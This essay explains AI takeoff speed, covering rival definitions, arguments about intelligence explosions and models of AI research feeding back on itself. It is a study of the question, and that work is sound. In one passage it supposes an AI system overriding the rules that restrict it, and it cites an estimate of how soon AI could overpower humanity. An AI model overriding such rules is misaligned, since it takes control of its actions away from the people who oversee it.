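# AI takeoff speed: how quickly AI could move past human level, and how long human cognitive advantages would last

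## What takeoff speed means and what counts as losing an advantage

AI takeoff is the period in which AI passes from human-level ability to ability far beyond that of the best humans, and takeoff speed describes how long that period lasts. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". The philosopher Nick Bostrom devoted a chapter of his book *Superintelligence* (2014) to the timing of such an event, and most later definitions are responses to his or revisions of it.

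One view is that once AI matches people at cognitive work, any advantages people still hold will soon disappear. AISafety.info, a site of introductory articles, says human intelligence may fill only a small window in the range of possible intelligence, so a steadily improving system would not stay inside it for long. This view combines two claims, that AI keeps improving quickly past human level and that people's remaining strengths disappear when it does. The first could be true without the second if, for example, AI far surpassed the best mathematicians while people stayed better, for decades, at working out what a client actually wants.

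Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report*, written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy in 2023, explains why the speed matters. A faster takeoff leaves less time to act on warning signs and to do safety research on systems that resemble the dangerous ones but are not yet dangerous. It also leaves less time for the technology to spread, so fewer companies or states would have it. For a given difficulty of building human-level AI, a faster takeoff means human-level AI arrives later, because weaker systems do less to speed up the research.

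### Three yardsticks

Bostrom measured takeoff speed by the time between a system reaching roughly human level and reaching strong superintelligence, an intellect vastly greater than that of present-day humanity combined. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, lists his categories as fast (minutes to days), moderate (months or years) and slow (decades or centuries). The categories reflect what people could do in the time available. Over decades, governments could react and engineers could test each stronger system before building the next, but hardly anyone could do anything in a few hours. Cotton-Barratt and Ord instead use fast for days, weeks or months and slow for years or decades, so a two-year takeoff is moderate in Bostrom's terms and slow in theirs.

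Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed in 2018 to define takeoff speed by world economic growth instead. He calls takeoff slow if world output completes a doubling within some four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles (and likewise an eight-year doubling before a two-year one). Otherwise it is fast. His test is whether growth speeds up in stages. World output now takes roughly two decades to double, so even his slow takeoff would have no modern precedent. Daniel Kokotajlo searched historical estimates for cases in which output doubled in some number of years without ever having doubled in four times as many years before. He found two apparent cases, both earlier than 3000 BC, the older roughly coinciding with the start of farming. Matthew Barnett's catalogue *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* (2020) points out that the scheme leaves out the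 possibility that output might never double within a year. Barnett calls the belief that growth will never come close to that rate "no takeoff".

Davidson measures takeoff as the time from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to when it could readily automate all of them. A cognitive task is any part of a job that someone could do remotely or that the brain does, including a plumber's diagnosis of a leak. Davidson weights each task by what people earned doing it in 2020. "Readily" means that firms would find it profitable to adapt their work to the AI and could do so within a year if they made it a priority. "Automate" requires enough computing power to run as many copies of the AI as it takes to replace everyone doing the task. Davidson admits that the 20% is fairly arbitrary, but a few isolated successes, such as self-driving vehicles, could produce 5%, and at 50% the transformation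 might already be under way. He calculates that AI at the 20% mark could add about $10 trillion a year to a world economy of $100 trillion, about half of which goes to labour.

Davidson's endpoint is AI that does essentially all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. Bostrom starts measuring at about that point, so Davidson's period comes just before Bostrom's. Davidson chose the earlier period because he thinks the larger disagreement is about it.

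An invented timeline shows how widely the verdicts can differ. In it, AI can automate 20% of cognitive tasks in January 2030 and all of them in January 2042. Four days later, it exceeds the combined intellect of humanity. World output doubles between 2030 and 2038, again by 2042, again by 2044 and once more by 2045.

| Yardstick | What it measures | The invented timeline |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Clock time from human level to strong superintelligence | Four days: fast |
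| Christiano | Whether a four-year doubling of world output precedes the first one-year doubling | The four-year doubling ends in 2042 and the one-year doubling begins in 2044: slow |
| Davidson | Time from 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks | Twelve years: slow beside the three years of his median estimate |

Suppose the only change is that governments keep AI out of nearly all workplaces until 2044. Output grows at its old pace until then and doubles in the following year. The takeoff now counts as fast under Christiano's definition. The other two definitions give the same result as before, because AI's abilities developed on the same dates.

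### Capability, impact and the word "continuous"

Davidson distinguishes capability takeoff, the rise in what AI systems can do as they approach and pass human intelligence, from impact takeoff, the rise in their effects on the world. His own yardstick measures capability, since it concerns what AI could automate whether or not anyone allows it, while Christiano's measures impact. A fast capability takeoff makes a fast impact takeoff more likely, but each can happen without the other. Regulation, caution and equipment shortages might ease only over decades, so that a sudden jump in capability changes the economy slowly. Capability could also rise gradually while rules hold AI's impact near zero, until a system capable of overriding the rules does so and the impact arrives all at once. Physical inputs also limit impact. In the growth model that Davidson uses, unlimited cognitive labour raises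 world output only about fourfold if the stock of machines and the level of technology stay fixed.

Output figures can also mislead when nothing obstructs AI. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* describes an economy in which the AI-driven part starts out tiny but grows faster than everything else. That part barely shows in total output until shortly before it dominates, so gradual technological progress appears as a sudden change in the economic statistics.

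Ajeya Cotra, on the blog Planned Obsolescence, prefers a measure between capability and output, the speed of progress in physical technology such as batteries, materials and spacecraft. If AI can do all the intellectual work of the scientists in these fields by 2028, the measure is how many years of progress, at the old human pace, each calendar year would then bring. On the classic fast view, physical technology changes little for some months while AI improves itself, and then centuries' worth of inventions arrive within months or even days. On the slow view, AI must first automate the physical industries that supply it, but the world still becomes unrecognisable within years. Cotra suspects that most people who doubt the danger expect a modest speed-up or none. She thinks many of them now expect human-level AI soon, and disagree with those who are worried mostly about what happens after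 that.

Barnett calls progress "continuous" if it is roughly what an observer would expect from extrapolating the past. A discontinuity is a jump well above that trend, and its size is the number of years of earlier progress it packs together. Continuous progress can still be fast. A quantity that has to grow 10,000-fold takes a little over thirteen years if it doubles every year and a little over thirteen months if it doubles every month, and both paths are smooth. In *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, the blogger Scott Alexander compares the situation to the face of Mount Everest, where each point is only slightly above or below its neighbours but nobody would want to ski down. What counts as continuous also depends on which period the observer extrapolates from. Someone extrapolating from the eighteenth century would have badly underestimated the nineteenth.

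People often say "slow" when they mean "smooth", which has caused a lot of confusion. The forum post *slow takeoff is a terrible term for maybe even faster* argues that a smooth takeoff may well finish at an earlier date, because the AI systems of each stage help build those of the next. One commenter noted that "slow" means more than ten years to one person and more than six months to another. He suggested specifying a start, an end and a number of years instead.

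### Why human level is not one point

The starting point of a takeoff, human-level AI, is hard to define because AI will pass people at different tasks in different years. Calculators passed every human at arithmetic long ago. Even on a single task, AI may take a while to cross the human range, the span of performance from a beginner to the best human. AI Impacts' *At-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI* argues that by the time an AI has the full set of human skills, it will be far beyond people at many of them. A machine that competes with people on an even footing, which the phrase "human-level" suggests, may never exist.

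So the length of a takeoff depends a good deal on where an author starts the clock. An author who waits until AI has mastered the last human skill will record a short takeoff, because AI may already have covered most of the distance to superintelligence by then. According to Cotra, people who expect "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, a loose name for human-level AI) within a year or two often mean something fairly mild by it, which makes the takeoff that follows seem longer.

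AI Impacts (2014) distinguishes AI that can do what a person does at any cost from AI that can do it for what a person costs. A machine that did a scientist's work for ten billion dollars a year would meet the first standard but would not replace any scientists. The expert surveys that AI Impacts describes include price in their definition, which requires machines to do every task "better and more cheaply than human workers". They exclude tasks that by definition require a human, such as jury service.

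### Four ways to lose an advantage

"People will lose their advantage" can mean at least four things, and years may separate them.

Losing an advantage can mean that AI matches the best human at a task. This is the usual sense in reports of a machine beating a champion, and it covers only skill.

Losing an advantage can mean that AI does the work as well for less money. Davidson expected this to happen soon after people lost their lead in skill, because at the prices in his report, computing power equal to a middling estimate of the brain's could be rented for about $10 an hour. He acknowledged that heavy demand for chips could push prices back up, and that the first system able to do a valuable task might be very expensive to run. People can also lose work to a cheaper machine while they are still better at it. AI Impacts imagines a machine that takes over all hairdressing by giving slightly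 worse haircuts at a far lower price.

In a third sense, humans keep an advantage as long as working with them improves an AI's results. An AI that equals the best human may still do better with human help, because the two make different mistakes and each can catch some of the other's. The advantage ends when the person's corrections do as much harm as good. AISafety.info cites chess and Go, where programs stopped benefiting from human input within years of matching the best players.

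The last kind of advantage is comparative advantage, the economists' term for being able to do a task while giving up less other work than someone else would. Suppose an AI system can write 100 letters in an hour or check 50 contracts, while a person can write 10 letters or check one contract. The AI is ten times as fast at letters and fifty times as fast at contracts. If AI hours are scarce, the person is still useful and should write letters, where they are least far behind. An hour of the person's letter-writing frees six minutes of the AI's time, enough to check five contracts, while the person could have checked only one in that hour.

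Strictly speaking, comparative advantage disappears only if AI is ahead by the same factor at everything, but its value can collapse long before that. Suppose a person takes an hour to write ten letters that an AI could write in six minutes. Nobody will pay the person more than six minutes of the AI would cost. If an AI hour costs $200, the person can earn up to $20 an hour. If it costs $1, the limit is ten cents, and the trouble of passing the letters to a human and checking them would cancel the gain. People who say that humans will lose even their comparative advantage usually mean that the task at which humans are least behind will no longer pay enough to live on.

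### Computing power and algorithmic efficiency

How soon AI hours become that cheap depends on computing power, which AI developers use for three purposes. They use training computing power to build a model, inference computing power to run the finished model whenever it answers a question or carries out a task, and experiment computing power to test ideas for the next model. The same chips can often serve any of these purposes, so a company that wants more computing power for one must buy more chips or take them from another.

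Training a leading model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it. In another essay on Planned Obsolescence, Davidson worked through the numbers for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. Outside estimates put its training at about 3 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, or 3 × 10¹⁸ a second over an assumed four months. Producing one token (a word or piece of a word) takes about 10¹² operations, so the same hardware could then run the model at about three million tokens a second. That is enough for 300,000 simultaneous tasks at ten tokens a second each. These figures are rough and rest on guesses about an unpublished design, but they show why the first AI able to do a researcher's job would probably arrive as many researchers at once.

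Chips are only part of what determines how capable a model becomes. Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the computing power needed to train an AI to a given capability: if a new method reaches last year's level with half the operations, efficiency has doubled. Davidson combines it with hardware and money in a quantity that he calls effective compute:

effective compute = algorithmic efficiency × operations per dollar × dollars spent

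The three factors multiply, so a developer who doubles the budget, buys chips that do 1.5 times as much per dollar and doubles algorithmic efficiency has six times as much effective compute. In 2023 Davidson estimated that algorithmic efficiency doubles roughly every year. It is the factor that research can raise without new chips, although researchers, whether human or AI, still need computing power for their experiments.

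## Arguments for and against a quick passage beyond human level

### Good's argument and its missing premise

Good's argument for an intelligence explosion, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), takes up only a few lines. It starts from an "ultraintelligent machine", which he defined as a machine that can far surpass anyone, however clever, at every intellectual activity. In steps, it runs:

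1. An ultraintelligent machine outdoes every person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines would design better ones still, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

The first three steps are hard to fault, but the fourth does not follow from them. Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that Good assumes the process can repeat, with one AI building a second and the second a third. Each system could be better than the last while the gains shrink. Suppose the first ultraintelligent machine scores 100 on some test of design ability, and its successors add 10 points, then 5, then 2.5 and so on. No machine in that series reaches 120. If each machine is instead 10% better than the one before, the twenty-fifth successor scores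 over 1,000. Good's premises are compatible with both series, so he also needs to assume that each improvement makes the next one easy enough to stop the gains from shrinking.

He also doesn't indicate how long a generation takes. Twenty-five generations would take twenty-five years at one a year, but about six months at one a week.

Good also assumed more than he needed to by starting from a machine that surpasses people at everything, which by definition leaves them no advantage. An intelligence explosion requires only the abilities used to improve intelligence, as Benthall (2017) observes in *Don't Fear the Reaper*. An AI could start improving itself while people were still better at negotiating or teaching, and we can't infer from Good's argument when they would lose that lead.

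In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013), a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and a long-standing advocate of the fast view, treats the missing premise as a question about quantities. He asks how much further improvement an AI gets when it uses its intelligence to improve itself. He illustrates the question with the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite that Enrico Fermi's team started up in Chicago in December 1942. The chain reaction in such a pile grows if k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to, is above 1, and dies out if k is below 1.

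In Fermi's pile k was 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. It grew that slowly only because about 0.6% of the neutrons appeared after a delay. If k had been 1.0006 without the delayed neutrons, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second. The return per round is the same in both cases, but the second reaction is over a thousand times as fast because its rounds are shorter. The example shows how a takeoff's speed depends on two unknowns, the return from each round of improvement and the length of the round, though Yudkowsky does not claim that AI resembles uranium.

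Yudkowsky sketches a case for each range of k. It might be below 1 because many problems in computer science demand exponentially more computing power for each equal gain in performance. A million copies of the mathematician John von Neumann would then achieve only slightly more than one copy would. It might be just above 1 because the world economy, in which clever people reinvest what they invent, has grown roughly exponentially for decades. Or it might be far above 1 because an AI could reinvest its discoveries in its own hardware and algorithms, whereas people have never been able to use theirs to get bigger brains or faster neurons. Yudkowsky defends this last case but does not measure k, and he calls for others to formalise the problem.

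### Chalmers's version and Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Chalmers put the argument more carefully in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). He argues that "absent defeaters", there will be human-level AI before long, AI more intelligent than any human soon after, and superintelligence soon after that. Defeaters are anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a disaster, a lack of interest or deliberate prevention. Chalmers allows "before long" to mean centuries and "soon after" to mean decades, so someone could accept his argument and still expect a slow takeoff in Bostrom's sense.

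Chalmers also states the premise that Good left out, which he calls the proportionality thesis. As Yudkowsky quotes it, the thesis is that a given increase in a system's intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. Chalmers needs only some self-amplifying capacity that correlates with the abilities people care about, where a system with more of that capacity can build systems with proportionally more of it. He does not require intelligence to be a single quantity.

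His evidence for the thesis comes partly from differences between people. Alan Turing was not vastly more intelligent than the average person, but he laid the groundwork for the computer, which the average person does not come close to doing. So a modest increase in ability may greatly increase what a designer can produce. This is a reason to expect substantial gains from the first step beyond human level, but it is weak evidence about later steps, when the easier improvements may be gone.

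David Thorstad, also a philosopher, disputes the growth premise in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He argues against the claim that machine intelligence will grow at an accelerating rate for long enough to exceed ours by orders of magnitude. He thinks a claim this strong needs strong evidence, and that the evidence is against it. Good ideas get harder to find as a field matures, a single slow stage can hold up a whole research process, and hardware runs into physical limits. Decades of exponential growth in computing power have also brought only roughly linear improvement in, for example, chess ratings and weather forecasts.

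His point about ideas holds for ordinary science. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), who include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, accept in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that fields such as drug development and computer hardware have needed far more researchers to keep up the same rate of progress. But automated AI research would add to its own workforce as it progressed. The outcome depends on whether that workforce grows faster than the research gets harder, and the estimates they cite lean towards yes, with wide uncertainty.

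The chess evidence is weaker than it looks because chess ratings are logarithmic. An extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten, so a steady gain in points is an exponential gain in odds. Physical limits affect where growth stops more than how fast it gets there. Thorstad's best objection is therefore the one about slow stages, and Chan and colleagues concede that no data exist on which research tasks will be hard to automate.

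Even if Thorstad is right to doubt that AI would keep accelerating over many orders of magnitude, a fast takeoff doesn't require it. If AI improved quickly for eighteen months, passed every living expert by a wide margin and then stalled, people would still have lost their lead.

### Bostrom's formula

Bostrom replaced Good's prose with a ratio:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

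Optimisation power is the effort that people and machines put into making an AI system more intelligent, and recalcitrance is the system's resistance to improvement. Bostrom argues that optimisation power will rise once AI reaches human level, because success attracts money and talent. He expects it to rise faster after what he calls crossover, when the AI does most of the work of improving itself. He also expects recalcitrance to fall or stay low for a while. He therefore thinks a takeoff of minutes to years is more likely than one of decades.

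The formula is true by definition, so its predictions depend on how its two parts change. Benthall considers two cases in which the AI's contribution to its own improvement is proportional to its intelligence. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance rises in step with intelligence, the two cancel out and the AI gains about the same amount each year. Benthall says this does not rule out an explosion, but that recalcitrance deserves serious attention before anyone predicts one.

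Exponential growth, which Benthall equates with an explosion, need not be quick either. Intelligence takes about seven years to double if optimisation power divided by recalcitrance equals 10% of the system's current intelligence per year, and about twenty-five days if it equals ten times current intelligence per year. Bostrom gives no units for any of the three quantities, so his formula can't be used to determine which of these cases applies.

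He gives reasons to expect low recalcitrance. A single missing insight might arrive when everything else is in place. A project might buy far more hardware. An AI that had just learned to read at human level might quickly absorb the whole internet. A comment on *Superintelligence 6* objects to the last two reasons because developers would probably have used these resources on the way to human level. Developers did so with reading, training language models on much of the internet long before the models could do a researcher's job. Chan and colleagues expect that after 2028 new internet data will no longer be enough to sustain even the present rate of progress.

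Crossover is also further off than it may sound. In an example from the same post, Google makes its search engine 10% faster. If Google's staff spend 0.5% of their working hours on searches, they save 0.05% of their time, and the next improvement arrives 1.0005 times as fast. A tool gives its makers a large boost only when it does a large part of their work. Extra effort also doesn't always speed up progress. The post's author compared a steep rise in funding for renewable energy in the early 1980s with several measures of progress in the field and found surprisingly little relationship between them.

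Benthall also argues that at least one ability, prediction, resists self-improvement. An AI can make its calculations more accurate only until they are exact, and faster only up to the limit of its hardware. It cannot sensibly rewrite its starting assumptions without new evidence. To improve further, it needs more data or more machines, which must come from the outside world. These limits are real, but Benthall does not show that present systems are close to them. Davidson's estimate that algorithmic efficiency doubles roughly every year suggests that a lot of room for improvement remains.

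### The narrow human range

Another argument for speed does not depend on AI improving itself. Yudkowsky argues that a village idiot and Einstein are close together on a scale of intelligence that starts with mice and chimpanzees and runs far beyond Einstein, though people tend to picture the two men near opposite ends. They have brains of the same design and nearly the same size, and both differ far more from a chimpanzee than from each other. On this view, AI will cross the human range quickly, because the range is small and there is no reason for progress to stop there. *Superintelligence 6* summarises a related point from Bostrom, that people may see every system below human level as merely stupid and so overestimate how hard such systems are to improve.

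The essay *What is superintelligence?* (2016) gives an illustrative timeline in which computers match rats in 2020, chimpanzees in 2035, the village idiot in 2050 and Einstein in 2055. By 2060 they are as far beyond Einstein as he is beyond the village idiot. The gap between the village idiot and Einstein takes only five years because the timeline assumes that it is a third as long as the gap between the chimpanzee and the village idiot, and that AI advances at a constant speed. If AI slowed to a quarter of that speed on reaching human level, the same gap would take twenty years.

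AI progress could well slow around human level. Much of it has come from imitating human work, and Chan and colleagues note that people may struggle to produce useful demonstrations for systems better than themselves. In mathematics and programming, developers have avoided this problem by letting models attempt problems and learn from whether the attempts succeed. This method would take longer where feedback is slow or costly, as in much of biology.

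The distances between levels of intelligence are also doubtful. A commenter on *Superintelligence 6* asks how to compare a computer with a more powerful one. The more powerful computer might count as twice as intelligent because it calculates twice as many square roots in a given time, or as more intelligent by a fixed amount because it forecasts the weather a few days further ahead. Turing would be close to the average person on a scale of brain anatomy, but very far away on a scale of contributions to computing. MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation* argues that intelligence matters here for its potential to solve practical problems. This standard is sensible, but it makes the human range look wider, because people differ so much in the problems they can solve.

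Converting distance into time requires an estimate of how much effort each stretch takes. Yudkowsky looks to evolution for one. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so gains in intelligence apparently did not become exponentially harder as brains approached ours. He calls this version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified". It is some evidence against a barrier at human level, but natural selection and engineers work differently, and what was easy for one may be hard for the other. AI's record in particular tasks, such as chess and Go, is more direct evidence.

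### What software can do that people cannot

Once a company has trained a model that can do a job, it can run as many copies as its chips allow, at any hour, and what one copy learns could in principle improve all of them. The copies may also think faster than people. A microprocessor ticks about ten million times as often as a neuron fires, according to *Bostrom flies by an issue that's very important*, a reading-group discussion of *Superintelligence*. That ratio overstates how much faster a model would think, because a model performs an enormous number of operations to produce each word.

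In 2023, on Planned Obsolescence, Davidson imagined a future GPT-6 as good at AI research as the average OpenAI researcher. OpenAI could then go from hundreds of researchers to tens of millions. It could also run a million copies at ten times human speed instead of ten million at human speed. The GPT-6 that OpenAI built falls short of this. Chan and colleagues report that it fails some research debugging tasks that experienced people at the company can complete in hours or days.

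Chan and colleagues also estimate how large an AI workforce today's chips could support. OpenAI has enough computing power for running models to generate about 10¹³ tokens a day. On a set of AI research tasks, models produced about 5 × 10⁵ tokens on average in runs of up to eight hours, which Chan and colleagues take as a researcher's working day. So:

10¹³ tokens a day ÷ (5 × 10⁵ tokens per researcher-day) = 2 × 10⁷ researchers

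That is 20 million. They give a range of 2 million to 200 million, because a day's work could take ten times as many tokens or a tenth as many.

The estimate counts the tokens that models used on the tasks, whether or not they did them as well as a researcher would. It therefore describes a future system with expert-level ability and running costs like those of present models. If the first system with that ability cost a hundred times as much to run as present models do, the estimate would fall from 20 million to 200,000. The estimate also assumes that the company would move every chip that now serves its customers to research.

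The method comes from *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, and its results show how rough these numbers are. Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's output in 2025 at 19 trillion tokens a day. If a person thinks at 380 words a minute for eight hours a day, that equals the output of about 80 million workers. A comparison based on the number of tokens GPT-5 used on software tasks of known length gives between 2.4 and 24 million. Epoch AI settled on 7 million, with a range of 400,000 to 300 million, and only for tasks that AI could already do. Dividing the computing power behind that output by an estimate of the brain's computing power gives only 100,000.

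Even 100,000 would be about ten times the roughly 10,000 people Epoch AI counts at the leading AI companies, not all of whom are researchers. So the workforce would probably grow many times over under nearly any of these assumptions, but progress might not speed up in proportion. Chan and colleagues think AI progress would slow dramatically if today's researchers were ten times fewer or slower. That seems right, but it does not show that ten times as many researchers would speed progress up as dramatically, since the extra researchers may duplicate one another's work. In a July 2026 report summarised in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, Phil Trammell argues that limits on dividing, coordinating and recombining research could hold back even millions of virtual researchers.

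Chan and colleagues admit that even an extremely large number of mediocre researchers may be unable to replace one genius. If so, the workforce estimate overstates what competent AI could do and understates what brilliant AI could do. Ord similarly separates having more AI workers from having cleverer ones. When AI research makes models cheaper to run, the company gets more copies with the same ability, which he calls a labour explosion. An intelligence explosion in Good's sense requires the copies themselves to become cleverer. A labour explosion might well lead to an intelligence explosion, but an economy could also have millions of competent AI workers and still rely on its best people for the hardest problems.

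### The case for gradual change

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, argued against Yudkowsky in a 2008 exchange of blog posts, which MIRI later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). He began with UberTool, an imaginary company that owns tools useful for improving one another and plans to improve them in secret until it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that such a plan had even a tiny chance of working, and why the same plan should be more believable for a small team with a self-improving AI.

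Hanson's example was the engineer Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 the team showed a thousand computer professionals the first mouse seen in public, along with hypertext, email and video conferencing. Few people have had such a head start on so important a technology. But the team did not become radically productive, even at improving its own tools, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that useful tools require "thousands of small insights", which usually build up across a large community of makers and users. Because information also leaks between competitors, a firm that makes a breakthrough will rarely stay far ahead for long.

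Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools did too little to improve the process that produced them. A mouse makes an engineer slightly faster but doesn't improve the engineer's brain, which does the difficult part. An AI that redesigns AI improves the part that does the designing. Yudkowsky thought this explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart's laboratory did not. Hanson said he did not see that AIs had more of this cumulative advantage than human teams with good tools. The Google arithmetic supports Yudkowsky on Engelbart, whose tools took over only a small part of the team's work, but it doesn't show when AI will take over most of it.

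Hanson also expects faster change than his position might suggest. Yudkowsky cites a 1998 paper in which Hanson predicts that machine intelligence will make the world economy double in a month to a year. He denies, however, that one project will get far ahead of everyone else. Leaks between projects do seem to be common. Chan and colleagues cite a May 2026 estimate that open models trail the best closed ones by four months. But if AI progress became ten times as fast and the delay stayed at four months, the leader's advantage would equal more than three years of progress at today's pace.

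In the 2018 essay where he defines slow takeoff, Christiano argues that change will be gradual because someone will build an AI that is mediocre at improving AI before anyone builds one that is very good at it. Companies would use even the mediocre version because it would be valuable, so the world would already be changing quickly when the stronger one arrived. People often cite human evolution as a counterexample, since a fairly small change from a chimpanzee-like brain gave humans control of the planet. Christiano replies that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for their ability to invent technology, whereas AI developers try to make every generation of their systems as useful as they can.

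The arithmetic of Fermi's pile partly supports both sides. Below k = 1 there is no explosion, but each unit of outside effort produces 1 ÷ (1 − k) units in total. The AI therefore doubles the effect of human research at k = 0.5 and multiplies it by ten at k = 0.9. People would notice an effect that large before AI research could sustain itself, much as Christiano expects. But moving from 0.9 to just over 1 takes only a small further improvement. Fermi's neutron count levelled off after each earlier adjustment, but after the last one it kept climbing until he shut the pile down.

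Davidson agrees with Christiano that progress will probably be continuous, but still expects the final part of it to be very fast. Scott Alexander had suggested that AI might reach the level of a human genius in the 2030s and become able to destroy the world in the 2040s. Davidson guessed in response that less than a year would separate AI that matches experts at AI research from AI that could easily overpower humanity, because the expert-level systems would speed up all the work that followed. He based this judgement on a model with many uncertain inputs. It also assumes that companies use their AI for AI research, which he thinks they would be tempted to do but could choose not to.

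## Models of AI research feeding back on itself

Economists have a standard equation for how research effort turns into progress. Charles Jones published it in 1995 to explain growth in whole economies, and researchers now apply it to AI research done by AI. Unlike Good's argument and Bostrom's formula, it contains quantities that people can measure. It also has a threshold that determines whether progress speeds up or fades.

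### The research equation

In the form that Chan and colleagues use, the equation is:

dA/dt = E^λ · A^(1−β)

A is software quality, meaning everything that makes AI better without extra chips. Researchers usually measure it by algorithmic efficiency. The left-hand side is the speed at which A rises, and E is the amount of research labour. The exponent λ (lambda) allows for researchers duplicating one another's work. Doubling the number of researchers makes progress twice as fast if λ is 1, but only 1.41 times as fast if λ is 0.5.

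The exponent β (beta) describes how much harder ideas get to find as the field advances. Dividing both sides by A turns the speed into a growth rate and makes the effect of β easier to see:

growth rate of A = E^λ ÷ A^β

If β is 1 and the workforce stays the same size, the growth rate halves every time A doubles. Chan and colleagues accept that ordinary science gets harder in this way. As evidence, they cite *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, 2020), which covers industries from agriculture to semiconductors. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) also cites it as evidence.

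The equation also tells us how much extra research effort a field needs. To keep the growth rate steady while A doubles, the workforce has to grow by a factor of 2^(β/λ). Economists turn that fraction upside down and call it the returns to research effort:

r = λ/β

The parameter r is the number of doublings of software quality (A) that one doubling of research effort can sustain. To keep its pace through the next doubling of A, a field needs 41% more researchers if r is 2, and four times as many if r is 0.5.

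In the industries that Bloom and his co-authors studied, better technology doesn't produce more researchers. If AI does all the research, it does. Chan and colleagues assume that the automated workforce grows in proportion to software quality, so E = c·A for some constant c. Putting this into the growth equation gives:

growth rate of A = c^λ · A^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as A rises. If they are equal, the growth rate stays constant, and if λ is smaller, it falls. Since λ > β means the same as r > 1, progress speeds up only when r is above 1. Each doubling of software quality doubles the workforce. When r is above 1, less than a doubling of the workforce would have been enough to maintain the pace, so the next doubling of software quality comes sooner.

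The threshold r = 1 is similar to k = 1 in Fermi's pile, except that the pile's reaction dies out below its threshold. When r is below 1, AI keeps improving, but by a smaller percentage each year. As Cunningham and colleagues point out, AI could therefore do every part of AI research without setting off an intelligence explosion.

The assumption that E is proportional to A suits what Ord calls a labour explosion, in which models become cheaper to run, so a company can run more copies. Chan and colleagues assume that if better software instead makes models cleverer, the gain is equivalent to a proportional increase in the number of researchers, an assumption they call "potentially questionable".

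Chan and colleagues calculate that, if the assumption is roughly right, even the present pace of efficiency gains would multiply the workforce by 100 within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

### An acceleration in seventeen months

Chan and colleagues work through an example with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.39. The exponents differ by 0.39, so each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31. Each doubling then takes 76% as long as the one before.

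They set the first doubling at 4.5 months, which is a recent estimate of how quickly software improvements alone double algorithmic efficiency. The second then takes 3.4 months, the third 2.6 and the fourth 2.0. For progress to become ten times as fast, A has to double about 8.5 times. Chan and colleagues round this up to nine and add the periods together:

4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) ÷ (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

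The ninth doubling takes about two weeks. At that point, AI advances as much in about five weeks as it does in a year at today's pace.

If the doublings go on forever, the periods add up to 4.5 ÷ 0.24, or about 19 months. The model therefore reaches infinite software quality two months after passing the tenfold mark, which is impossible. Chan and colleagues say that the equation breaks down in this limit, because researchers have to solve some problems in sequence and hardware can only run so fast. At some point r must fall below 1, but nobody knows how much progress is possible before it does, so the equation can only describe how an acceleration might begin.

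The figure of 17 months also depends on more than r, the ratio of λ to β. That ratio determines whether progress accelerates, but the difference between λ and β determines how quickly. If λ is 0.5 and β is 0.36, r is still 1.39, but the same calculation gives about 44 months until progress is ten times as fast.

A λ of 1.40 is also odd, because it means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, as if adding researchers made each of them more productive. Chan and colleagues get these exponents by averaging estimates from Ho and Whitfill, who describe such values in earlier work as unrealistic. Ho and Whitfill say there is too little data to determine each exponent separately, and hope that the ratio is more reliable. The figure of seventeen months therefore illustrates what the equation can produce, and I would put much less weight on it than on whether r is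 above 1.

### Where the estimates of r come from

Ho and Whitfill's estimates, published with Epoch AI in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), cover computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models. They measured progress using existing estimates of how fast software had improved in each field. They measured research labour by counting the papers each field produced every year, using the catalogue OpenAlex.

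The method compares doublings. If software quality doubled six times while the yearly number of papers doubled four times, r would be about 1.5. Ho and Whitfill had only an average rate of progress for each field, not a yearly record, so their estimates have wide ranges.

The central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The estimate for computer vision is 1.26, with a 90% interval from 0.73 to 2.09, and the estimate for language models is 1.89, with an interval from 1.07 to 3.21. Reinforcement learning has the widest interval, from 0.38 to 2.71. The intervals for computer vision and reinforcement learning include values below 1, at which progress would slow down even after full automation.

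The table shows the effect of changing only r, with β kept at 1.01 and the first doubling at 4.5 months, as in the example above.

| r | Where the value comes from | Second doubling | Ninth doubling | Total for nine doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.73 | Low end for computer vision | 5.4 months | 20 months | 97 months |
| 1.00 | The threshold | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 41 months |
| 1.26 | Central value for computer vision | 3.8 months | 1 month | 22 months |
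| 1.39 | Chan and colleagues' example | 3.4 months | 2 weeks | 17 months |
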